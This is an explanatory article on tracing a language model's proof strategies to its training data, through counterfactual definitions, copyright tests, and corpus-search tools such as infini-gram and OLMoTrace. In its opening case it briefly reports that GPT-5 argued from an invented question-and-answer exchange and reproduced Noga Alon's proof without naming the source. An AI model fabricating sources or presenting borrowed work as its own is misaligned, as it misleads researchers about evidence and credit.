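# Tracing a language model's proposed approach to its training documents: corpus search and influence functions

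## What it means for an approach to come from a document

Training-data tracing is the study of which documents led a language model to a particular output. Much of the early research concerned wording, since a model that repeats private or copyrighted text causes obvious problems. An approach is the method, plan, algorithm or proof strategy that a model proposes, as distinct from its wording and its answer. Approaches are harder to trace than wording because a model can describe one in new words without citing a source, and readers then cannot easily tell whether the idea came from a paper or the model worked it out.

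*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester, Eldan and colleagues, 2025) includes an account of how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan met this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5. Their question came from coding theory and concerns n points with a line joining every pair. A clique is a set of these points together with all the lines among them. A parity check picks out some of the lines, and a clique passes the check if it contains an even number of the chosen lines. They wanted to know the smallest number of checks needed for every clique of two or more points to fail at least one.

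About n randomly chosen checks are enough. GPT-5 first produced several faulty arguments that n was also the minimum, including one that relied on an invented exchange on a question-and-answer site. After the researchers objected, it produced a correct proof that at least n/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary. The proof turns each check into a quadratic polynomial with one variable per point. It then applies the Chevalley–Warning theorem, by which a system with too few equations must have a solution besides the trivial one. That extra solution is a clique that passes every check.

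The researchers then found, without GPT-5, a construction that needs exactly that many checks. Soon afterwards they learned that a short paper by Noga Alon, online for nearly three years, already had the same bound, and that GPT-5's half of the proof was the same as Alon's. When they asked GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, about the problem in a fresh session, it named Alon's paper. They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the later session adds little support for it, because a model that can search the web can name a paper it never learned from.

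A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, developers run it over a pretraining corpus, a huge general collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token slightly better. A document is one item in that collection. Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that the finished model has no index linking what it writes to what it learned from. Outsiders can download or search an open corpus, but they cannot inspect the training documents of a closed model, and all the major commercial models are closed.

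### Wording, answer and approach

An output can match a document in its wording, its final answer or its approach, and any of these can match without the others. A shared final answer is weak evidence that the approach came from the document, because every correct solution to the same question reaches that answer. For example, Guruswami and Gopalan got the same upper bound as Alon by a different construction.

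A proof and a document can also share an approach but almost no wording. In the same volume, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 to look for forgotten solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution to problem 515 follows from a paper on subharmonic functions that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. For problem 1043, the main work is in an older paper in German, and the solution is a side comment between two theorems in a later paper. A search for the wording of a model's English proof would miss these papers.

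Two approaches can also match to different degrees, depending on how specifically we describe them. "Use algebra modulo 2" describes many proofs in this area, while "apply Chevalley–Warning to the quadratic forms of the checks" describes very few, so a match on the second description is more surprising.

### How an approach reaches an output

In the simplest case, the model was trained on Alon's paper, memorised it and can reproduce its argument. The model may equally have learned the argument from a paraphrase or translation without being trained on the original. Sawhney and Sellke found that a 256-page survey makes the connection to problem 515 on page 27, so a model could learn it there. A model may also combine a lemma from one document with a strategy from another. Mossel argues that users cannot reliably tell a genuine synthesis from a paraphrase of one source or a blend of a few.

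After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models readily reproduce material from these later stages too, so a search confined to the pretraining corpus can miss the source. Users' conversations are another possible source. In the 2026 disputes over OpenAI's proofs, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said it was unclear whether mathematicians had unknowingly fed the models useful information (ČT24, *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*). OpenAI denies that its Navier–Stokes proof drew on an academic's unpublished work (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

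A model with web access can read the source while it works. GPT-5 Pro found the published solution to Erdős problem 339 on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The solution to problem 750 came only partly from a source, since GPT-5 found a paper proving a related statement and supplied the short missing step itself. When a model reads a source during a session, the evidence is the session transcript, if someone kept all of it.

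The remaining possibility is independent derivation, in which the model would have reached the approach without the document in question. Erdős problem 728, which Harmonic's system Aristotle solved in January 2026, may be an example. A forum participant with a strong record of finding overlooked papers then searched for an earlier solution and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) cautions that nobody can prove that no such paper exists.

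A model can reproduce even the exact wording of a passage without having trained on a copy of it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) filtered chosen passages out of the training data and found that models still completed some of them word for word. One was a run of calendar dates, which a model can continue by counting. Another listed the terms of American presidents, which a model can assemble from facts in other documents.

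### A counterfactual definition

These routes suggest a definition of copying that turns on what would have happened otherwise. Let D be everything the model trained on, including the later stages, and let d be a document that contains the approach. Compare two probabilities for the same request:

effect of d = P(approach, after training on D) − P(approach, after training on D without d and its paraphrases)

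Suppose the model proposes the approach in 40% of attempts. If a model trained without d would propose it in 2%, nearly all of those proposals depend on d. If a model trained without d would propose it in 38%, the document made almost no difference, and the approach counts as independently derived with respect to d. For a source that the model read during the session, the comparison is between runs with and without that source in its context, which takes far less compute.

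The idea adapts a measure from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They then calculated how much higher the average accuracy on each document was for models that had seen it than for models that had not. Their accuracy score counts correctly predicted tokens, so it measures memory for wording, whereas tracing an approach requires judging whether the output uses the same method.

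Their results also show why the definition has to include paraphrases. An unusual news item in capital letters scored 0.65, whereas templated articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because they exist in many near-identical versions and removing one changes little when others remain. Similarly, a famous proof that appears in fifty sets of lecture notes would seem not to come from any of them. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, deals with the equivalent problem in copyright by removing every work that stems from the protected one. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) goes further and proposes making a model forget a result and all the paths that lead to it, then asking for the result again. This tests how much a model can discover, and a model could fail it without having copied anything.

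Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a ratio instead of a difference. A model meets their criterion if, for some small k, it is at most 2^k times as likely to produce something similar to a work as a "safe" model trained without access to that work. They expect the safe model's probability to shrink exponentially with the length of the work, because a long work is unlikely to be reproduced by chance. This reasoning doesn't carry over to approaches, because a problem may have only two or three natural lines of attack, and a model that never saw a given paper could well choose the same one.

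The definition has a weakness where causes overlap. Suppose two mathematicians found the same proof independently and both papers are in D. Removing only one has no effect because the other remains, although the model plainly learned the proof from somewhere. Cohen quotes a legal version of this objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, that a copyist can't use the availability of another source as a defence. The remedy is to remove both papers and measure their combined effect. Removing a document can also have an effect even if the model didn't copy the approach from it. Deleting a textbook chapter on the Chevalley–Warning theorem might make the model much less likely to produce Alon's proof, even though the chapter does not contain that proof. The definition therefore requires both that the document contain the approach and that removing the document make the model less likely to propose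 it. Retraining a large model to measure this change is rarely affordable, so researchers use estimates such as influence functions, which are calculated from the model's gradients.

### Access, similarity and independent creation

Courts must decide whether one person copied another without being able to rerun the past. In the western United States, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* lets a plaintiff prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A striking similarity can be enough without separate proof of access. Either showing creates a presumption of copying, which the defendant may rebut with evidence of independent creation. In one case, the makers of a jewelled bee pin had access to a rival's pin and sold an obviously similar one, but the court accepted that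 they had designed theirs independently.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) is closely relevant to language models. The guitarist Jimmy Page owned an album containing the song he was accused of copying, and the jury found that he had access to the song but that the two works were not similar enough. On appeal, the court abolished a rule that had let plaintiffs show less similarity when they had stronger proof of access. It observed that access means less as almost everything becomes available online. Similarly, when a model is trained on much of the public web, a document's presence in the corpus is necessary for some of the routes above but is weak evidence for any of them. The court also listed coincidence, independent creation and a prior common source as alternatives to copying. A common source is an important possibility in mathematics, where a model and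 a recent paper may both have taken their argument from the same old lemma.

Only the structure of the legal test applies here. American copyright protects expression but not ideas, procedures or methods, so a model that takes a proof strategy from a document and rewrites it does not infringe copyright. The strategy's source matters for assigning credit and for judging whether the model can do the work unaided.

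Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, tried to quantify the similarity part of the test. Their "derivation similarity" is the complexity of producing the later work y from agreed background material, minus the complexity when the earlier work x is also available. Complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs y, plus the logarithm of its running time. In a dispute, the plaintiff offers a short program that uses x and the defendant offers one that does not. Unrelated works score zero. In the bee-pin case, a short packing procedure can arrange the jewels without the rival's design, so the score is low even if the arrangements are identical.

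Because copyright law doesn't protect ideas, Scheffler and colleagues put them in the background, where they don't add to either side's description length. To trace an approach, one would instead have to count the proof strategy and put only what the field already knew in the background. GPT-5's argument might then get a modest score, because with Chevalley–Warning in the background, the remaining instruction is little more than "write the checks as quadratic polynomials and apply the theorem". The exact score is uncomputable, and a party can shorten its description by adding helpful material to the background. Even an exact score would measure only how much x would help, not whether anyone used it. The Supreme Court's example of two poets who independently write identical poems would produce the highest possible score with no copying.

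### Weighing the evidence

In practice an investigator has neither the retrained model nor the shortest program, so they have to combine partial clues. They can use Bayes' rule to do this, multiplying the prior odds of copying by how many times more likely a clue is if the model copied the approach than if it derived it independently. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model copied, which is odds of 3 to 7. The investigator then finds a document with a closely matching approach. If such a match is 20 times more likely when the model copied than when it didn't, the odds become 60 to 7, or a probability of about 90%.

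If the chance of copying again starts at 30% and a search finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 26%. If the model copied, the search would miss the source with probability 0.80, because the source may be a paraphrase, in German, or in training data that the search does not cover. If the model derived the approach independently, the search would find nothing with probability 0.99. The odds of copying therefore move from 3:7 to 2.4:6.93. A search that missed a copied source just 10% of the time would lower the chance of copying to about 4%.

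The factor of 20 needs as much scrutiny as the search does. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested AI systems on research mathematics, with human referees. Two of the four AI-generated solutions to one problem resembled each other, and referees complained that they failed to cite similar arguments in the literature. The systems may have learned from the same papers. The argument may also be the one that most competent solvers would find. In that case, a match might be only twice as likely with copying as without it, which would raise the probability of copying from 30% to 46%.

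There is little real data on the prior. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports counts from a community register of AI work on Erdős problems. In the lower of its two counts, people found no comparable literature for 57 results produced with little human involvement, and found it only afterwards for 24 more. That is 24 out of 81, or about 30%. This figure measures how often people found an earlier paper, not how often a model copied one. Some of the 24 may be independent derivations, and some of the 57 may have sources that nobody has found yet.

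## How exact text search over a training corpus works

How often a search misses a copied source depends on which documents it covers and what it counts as a match. Exact text search counts only the same tokens in the same order, with nothing in between. This is a narrow test for an approach, but it takes little enough compute to run over everything a model trained on. The search needs an index to be fast. Without one, a disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes a second would take about two hours for each phrase to read through 4.6 trillion tokens stored at two bytes each.

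### A suffix array for seven tokens

Suppose the whole corpus is "colour the graph then merge the graph" and each word is one token. Number the positions from 0 to 6. A suffix is the text from one of these positions to the end, so there are seven suffixes. Here they are in alphabetical order, with a shorter suffix placed before a longer one that begins the same way:

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
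|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | colour the graph then merge the graph |
| 1 | 6 | graph |
| 2 | 2 | graph then merge the graph |
| 3 | 4 | merge the graph |
| 4 | 5 | the graph |
| 5 | 1 | the graph then merge the graph |
| 6 | 3 | then merge the graph |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions, [0, 6, 2, 4, 5, 1, 3]. The index doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because each one can be read from the corpus beginning at its starting position.

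Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. All occurrences of "the graph" are therefore in one unbroken block, and binary search finds each end of the block by repeatedly halving the list. The program first checks the middle entry, rank 3, which points to "merge the graph". That comes before "the graph" alphabetically, so the program discards ranks 0 to 3. The middle remaining entry, rank 5, matches, and so does rank 4, so the block starts at rank 4. A similar search for the other end finds that rank 6, "then merge the graph", does not match, so the block ends at rank 5. Ranks 4 and 5 hold positions 5 and 1, so the phrase occurs twice in the corpus, at those positions.

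The count comes from subtracting one rank from another, so a common phrase takes no longer to count than a rare one. Doubling the corpus adds only one halving step. Seven entries need about three steps, and a trillion need about 40.

### Infini-gram

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for corpora of up to 3 trillion tokens. They wanted to revive an old kind of language model, which predicts the next word by counting the words that followed the same phrase in a corpus. Earlier versions stored a count for every short phrase in a table. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases would take 28 terabytes, while the infini-gram index takes 10 terabytes and can count phrases of any length.

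The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token's number in the model's vocabulary and five for its entry in the suffix array. Building it for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The program splits a large corpus into pieces, searches them in parallel and adds up the counts. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes about 20 milliseconds whether it has two tokens or a thousand, because fetching data from disk takes nearly all the time. Liu and colleagues also indexed three other open corpora, Dolma (3 trillion tokens), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion), bringing the total to about 5 trillion.

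To retrieve documents, the program follows each entry in the matching block to its place in the corpus. A separate file lists where every document begins, and a second binary search in that file finds the document that contains the match. Another file holds details such as each document's web address.

Anyone can send queries to a free public service. In *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), Jiacheng Liu, who led the project, reports that the service had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025. Users can also join phrases with AND and OR. This is probably the most useful feature for tracing an approach, because it can find documents that use two technical terms near each other even if they share no sentence with the model's proposal. A search for "Chevalley" AND "clique", for example, might find a paraphrase of Alon's argument about parity checks. According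 to the service's documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the terms must be within 100 tokens of each other by default, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program checks only a random sample of them, so it can report zero matches for a combination that does occur.

Short matches are common, even in text that the corpus does not contain. Liu and colleagues tested human-written documents from outside the Pile's training set, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. For each token, they measured the longest run of text just before it that also appeared in the training set. The median run was six tokens, so a tool that highlighted every match of that length would highlight most of the page.

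### OLMoTrace

Infini-gram looks up a phrase the user has already chosen, but someone tracing a model's response doesn't know which phrase to choose. A response of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 spans. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that searches for all of them. They built it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes the training data of its OLMo language models.

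For each position in the response, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs anywhere in the training data. It does this with one lookup per position, rather than looking up one token, then two, and so on until the count reaches zero. It searches for the entire remainder of the response and finds where that text would fall in the sorted list of suffixes. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, because sorting puts the suffixes that share the longest beginnings next to each other.

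Suppose the corpus is still the seven tokens above and a model responds "first merge the graph then stop". The part of the response starting at "merge" would sort between rank 3, "merge the graph", and rank 4, "the graph". It shares three tokens with rank 3 and none with rank 4, so the longest match from "merge" is "merge the graph". The longest match from "the" is "the graph then", from "graph" it is "graph then", and from "then" it is just "then". "First" and "stop" match nothing.

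The tool then discards every match that lies inside a longer one. It goes through the matches from left to right and keeps each one only if it ends later than the match before it. "Merge the graph" and "the graph then" remain, while "graph then" and "then" do not. The real system also requires whole words and does not let a span continue past a full stop or a line break. Even if a model copied a whole proof word for word, OLMoTrace would therefore find a series of sentence-length matches, and the user would have to notice that they came from the same document.

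OLMoTrace then filters the spans by rarity. For each span, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, and it keeps the spans with the lowest products. Longer spans and rarer tokens both lower the product. Ten tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10⁻²⁰, but four tokens that each make up a millionth of it give 10⁻²⁴, so the shorter span ranks higher. The number of spans kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 spans for a 458-token response. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest spans. When they switched to the rarest, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 49% to 53%.

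For each remaining span, the tool fetches up to ten passages from the training data. If the span occurs more than ten times, the tool picks ten at random, so the document that a model learned a common phrase from will probably not be among them. OLMoTrace then combines passages from the same document and joins overlapping spans into one highlight. If both spans from the seven-token example passed the filter, the highlight would read "merge the graph then", a phrase that occurs nowhere in the corpus. Ai2's April 2025 announcement of the tool, *Going beyond open data*, warns users that this can happen.

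Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt plus the model's response. To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues used 98 real conversations and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each document's relevance from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings broadly agreed with a human expert's. About 63% of the top-ranked documents scored 2 or 3, meaning they were at least on the right topic. In the remaining conversations, more than a third, the top-ranked document shared some words with the response but not its subject.

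For example, the programmer Simon Willison asked Ai2's Olmo 3 model for a short biography of himself. One match was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a document about somebody else, and none of the documents he saw had anything to do with him (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*).

### Scale, cost and the authors' caveats

For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model that it supported at launch, OLMoTrace searches all the published training data:

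| Training stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion |

Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text, and post-training covers everything after it. Post-training supplies less than 0.04% of the tokens, but it was probably the reason Ai2's 13B model wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, when its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Ai2 used OLMoTrace to find post-training examples with the same date, and removed such statements from the 32B model's post-training data. The index includes the dataset for reinforcement learning but not the attempts the model made during that training, so a search would find no source document for a method that the model discovered and had reinforced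 there.

Liu and colleagues run the system on a rented machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of solid-state disk, with a second machine as a replica. They don't report the price. The system needs no graphics processors, and disk speed is the main limit. Each token of a response requires about 960 disk reads (40 halving steps, two reads per step, 12 pieces of the corpus), and the disks can perform 80,000 reads a second. In the test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the passages took 4.46 seconds on average.

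Liu and colleagues write that users should not assume the retrieved documents caused the output, or treat them as evidence or citations for it. Ai2 was less careful in its announcement of Olmo 3, which Willison quotes, promising that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". A match can leave the model's approach unexplained. In one of the paper's examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and the tool found its calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, written identically, in the post-training data. The model could have memorised that line, but the match doesn't show how it knew that the problem called for such a calculation.

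### What other indexes trade away

A suffix array takes up more space than the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this with an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that is common in bioinformatics. *Koala* (2023) had already used one to count phrases in pretraining corpora. An FM-index records the token immediately before each sorted suffix. In the seven-token corpus, the suffixes that begin with "graph" have ranks 1 and 2, and "the" comes before both of them, so "the graph" occurs twice. The search repeats this step, working backwards from the end of the phrase. The list of preceding tokens compresses well because similar suffixes tend to have the same tokens before them. The program can also rebuild the original text from this list, so it doesn't keep a separate copy. It stores only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array.

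The compressed index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues describe this as 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix array, by which they mean one with an entry for every byte. Infini-gram's array has one entry per token, so the saving over it is smaller. At seven bytes per token, Infini-gram's index of the Pile would take about 2.7 terabytes, between four and five times as much as the 0.59 terabytes for the compressed version.

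Compression makes searches slower. Counting a phrase of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but counting one of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds in the largest corpus, and retrieving 3,000 characters of a document takes up to 4.5 seconds. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, users can look up only one phrase at a time, without AND or OR. But compression also lets them search more text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their training data, would take 1,200 machine-days.

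They used the index to look for test questions that had leaked onto the web. Their method cuts a question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at each word, and calculates the fraction that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

η = (number of pieces found at least once) / (total number of pieces)

A question counts as clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is at least 80%. This tolerates small changes to the text, whereas a search for the whole question would fail if a single word had been altered. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had a noticeable share of leaked questions, and most of the leaked questions appeared together with the correct answer. Someone tracing a proof can search the same way for the problem statement as well as the model's response, since a page that states the problem verbatim may also contain a differently worded solution.

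*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) uses ElasticSearch, a commercial search engine, as part of a toolkit for studying what large corpora contain. The index covers 35 terabytes of text and takes up about twice that space. ElasticSearch uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. This suits searches for several words that may be anywhere in a document, and therefore searches for a topic. It is less suited to long quotations, because an inverted index has no efficient way to find phrases of arbitrary length (*Autoregressive Search Engines*, 2022).

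Other search tools have different limits. The ROOTS search tool covers the corpus behind BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022. It offers both exact and looser keyword search, but is of little use for tracing other models. Data Portraits, by Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme, tests only whether a string was in the training data. It stores compact fingerprints of short strings, so a developer can offer this test without publishing the data. It cannot show the surrounding document, and it occasionally reports a match for a string that isn't in the data. TokenSmith is a software library for searching, inspecting and editing training datasets, so its users must already have the data.

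SoftMatcha compares words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a search for "merge the graph" could also find "combine the network". This would catch a light paraphrase that infini-gram misses. The match still has to follow the query more or less word by word, so it would miss a proof that presents the same idea in a different order.

### What people can search in late 2026

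The table lists the main collections. The hosted index sizes come from the infini-gram and infini-gram mini documentation as of mid-2026.

| Training data | Size | How to search it | Does the search cover post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE (Instruct versions) | 4.6 trillion tokens each | infini-gram | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data | OLMoTrace | Unclear |
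| Olmicro | up to 5.3 trillion tokens | Download and index it | No post-trained models released |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.3 trillion tokens | infini-gram, infini-gram mini | No |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram | No |
| RedPajama | 1.4 trillion tokens | infini-gram | No |
| The Pile | 0.4 trillion tokens | infini-gram, infini-gram mini | No |
| C4 | 0.2 trillion tokens | infini-gram | No |
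| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | 65 terabytes of text | infini-gram mini | No |

The three models in the first row are the best subjects for a tracing study because a researcher can run any query over their pretraining, mid-training and post-training data together. They are old and weak by current standards, though, so they are unlikely to produce the research-level proofs whose origins people argue about.

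Olmo 3 is a stronger model from November 2025, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* advertises it as fully traceable to its training data. Users of Ai2's website can run OLMoTrace on the model's responses, but they cannot search its training data for phrases of their own through infini-gram, whose list of public indexes does not include that data. InfoQ (2025) reports that Ai2 also released Dolci, the model's post-training data, but it is unclear whether OLMoTrace searches it. A researcher who needs to rule out a post-training source should download the Dolci datasets and search them separately, which is easy if they are nearly as small as OLMo 2's post-training datasets.

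The newest release is Olmicro, a set of five small models that Ai2 published on 30 November 2026 for research on how language models learn. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says that the release includes the training data and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Ai2 also experimented with post-training, but *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says that Ai2 released neither the resulting models nor the code for that stage. A search of the training data would therefore not miss any post-training data for the models that people can download. An index for the largest Olmicro model would need up to 37 terabytes at infini-gram's seven bytes per token, and building it would take roughly a week on one large machine.

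Even with a complete index of an open corpus, a search may lead to text written by a model whose own training data is closed. The newsletter post *Open and Shut* describes how Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen to write some of the mathematical training data for the later stages, and used reasoning examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 for some of the harder material. If an Olmo model learned a proof strategy from one of these texts, a search could find the text, but nobody outside Alibaba or OpenAI could search for where Qwen or GPT-4 had learned the strategy.

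For closed models, researchers search the public web corpora instead of the training data. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes how a Stony Brook University group led by Tuhin Chakrabarty used infini-gram on a prize-winning short story that readers suspected a machine had written. The phrase "sour tang of fermenting" closely resembled a line on a fan-fiction website. Similar wording was therefore available online, but if a model wrote the story, it may never have trained on that page.

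## What a text match, or its absence, shows

Some phrases in a model's response will occur in the training data by chance. To estimate how often, multiply the size of the corpus by the frequency of each token in the phrase:

expected chance matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here N is the number of tokens in the corpus, and p₁ to pₙ are the frequencies of the phrase's n tokens. For the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 32B, the formula gives these figures:

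| Frequency of each token | Length of phrase | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12 tokens | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 tokens | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 tokens | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 tokens | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 tokens | 0.005 |

Rarity therefore matters more than length. A match of five rare tokens is much less likely to occur by chance than a match of twelve common ones. Liu (2025) reports in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* that OLMoTrace selects spans averaging 10.4 tokens. A ten-token phrase would occur by chance 460 times if each token had a frequency of 1 in 10, but only 0.00000005 times if each had a frequency of 1 in 100.

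These figures are for a single phrase chosen in advance. Someone who searches for every phrase in a response is much more likely to find a match by chance. A response of 458 tokens contains 452 seven-token phrases, and if each token has a 1 in 100 chance of matching, the expected number of chance matches is about 21. For eight-token phrases, it is about 0.2.

The formula also assumes that tokens occur independently, but in real text one word makes others more likely. "Warning" is much more common after "Chevalley" than elsewhere, so multiplying the words' frequencies makes "Chevalley–Warning theorem" look rarer than it is. OLMoTrace's rarity filter has the same flaw. People also copy text from one web page to another, so a phrase that one person wrote may occur a thousand times.

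Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, account for predictable text by using each token's probability given the text before it. They assume that this probability is at most about 0.29 for 90% of tokens. On that assumption, almost every run of 23 or more tokens should be absent from the Pile's 334 billion tokens unless somebody copied it. For a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 26 tokens. They acknowledge that the assumption may be too strong, and text such as a software licence clearly violates it.

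*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of whether unusual wording is also creative, estimates these probabilities from the corpus. For each token, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in an OLMo model's training data and calculates how often that token follows the run there. An investigator who used this method to rule out coincidence would have to leave the suspected source out of the counts. Otherwise, a phrase found only in that source would look completely predictable, because the corpus contains only one continuation of it.

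### How much of a model's wording is new

How surprising a match is also depends on how often models repeat their training data. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues studied three small models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. They had each model continue 1,000 passages and compared the results with the original human-written continuations. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word phrases were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in the human text. Among phrases longer than six words, a larger share was new in the models' text than in the human text.

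In exceptional cases, GPT-2 reproduced more than 1,000 words in a row. Long copied passages tended to appear more than once in the training data. For example, all three Wikipedia models produced the same 100 words about the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and those words occur 56 times in their training set.

Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Pythia, a family of eight open models trained on the Pile. In text from the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, 8% of two-token phrases were new, compared with 5% in human text written after the Pile was complete. For ten-token phrases, the figures were 93% for the model and 98% for people. They suggest that the larger models and training data might explain the difference from the earlier study.

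The choice of human text probably matters too. Merrill and colleagues also tested documents held out from the Pile, and these were less novel than the model's text at every length. A quarter of them shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% occurred there in full. McCoy and colleagues also took their human text from the same collections as the training data, so duplicates may have made people look less original than they were.

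A model's settings affect how many matches a search finds more than its size does. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token phrases from 93% to 71%. To judge whether a response contains unusually many matches, an investigator should therefore compare it with other responses from the same model at the same settings.

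*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) counts close paraphrases as well as exact matches with text in the RedPajama corpus. Lu, Sclar and colleagues calculated the share of a text's words that belong to no matching phrase of at least L words, for a range of values of L. Their Creativity Index is the sum of these shares. They found paraphrases by comparing word embeddings in the documents that BM25 ranked as most similar.

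When only exact matches counted, professional novelists scored 52% higher than the average of five models, including ChatGPT and an OLMo model. When close paraphrases also counted, the novelists' lead grew to 103%. For phrases of at least 11 words, the gap between the novelists and OLMo widened from 3.7 to 16.3 percentage points. Much of the wording with no exact match was therefore close to something already on the web. The comparison may favor the novelists somewhat, because Lu and colleagues had to remove documents that copied, quoted or cited the novelists' books.

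### Sources that a search misses

Even a response with entirely new wording can have a borrowed approach. Here are two descriptions of the GPT-5 proof about parity checks:

- "Turn every parity check into a quadratic polynomial, then use Chevalley–Warning to find a second common zero."
- "By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the degree-two forms attached to the tests vanish together at a nonzero point."

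The longest run of words the two texts share is the name of the theorem. If one were in the training data and a model wrote the other, an exact search for any longer phrase from the model's text would not find the training text. Merrill and colleagues argue more generally that the share of new wording is probably an upper limit on the share of new meaning, because repeated words usually repeat an idea, but new words can express an old one.

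Translation leaves even less matching text, often just names and formulas. Formulas may not match either, because authors write the same quantity as n(n−1)/2, C(n, 2) or a LaTeX command. In code, `total += price[i]` and `s += x[k]` can be the same step in an algorithm with different variable names. A search that compares tokens misses a match even if only the capitalization differs, because "string" and "stRing" become different tokens.

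The source may also be missing from the index. Lu and colleagues could not fairly score GPT-4 against RedPajama, because GPT-4's training data extended two years past RedPajama's and included private documents. Instead, they had three newer open models continue 150,000 sentences and used the output as a substitute corpus, assuming that models trained on similar data repeat similar phrases. This gave a useful comparison of style, but a match in such a corpus can't identify a source, because the matching text is another model's output.

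An empty search result is most informative when the index covers all of the model's training data and the investigator has searched for combinations of technical terms, different notations and likely translations.

### Matches that mislead

A long match can rule out coincidence without identifying a source. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia produced a 64-token passage from the Apache software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The model had surely memorised the passage, but not from any single copy. Proofs also contain stock phrases, such as "we proceed by induction on the number of vertices", and a match on one of these is little evidence of where a particular argument came from.

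Training on human feedback seems to make models' phrasing more conventional. Lu and colleagues found that it lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on exact matches but by only 9% when close paraphrases also counted. Some matches in a chatbot's response may therefore come from a preferred writing style, even if the content has no particular source.

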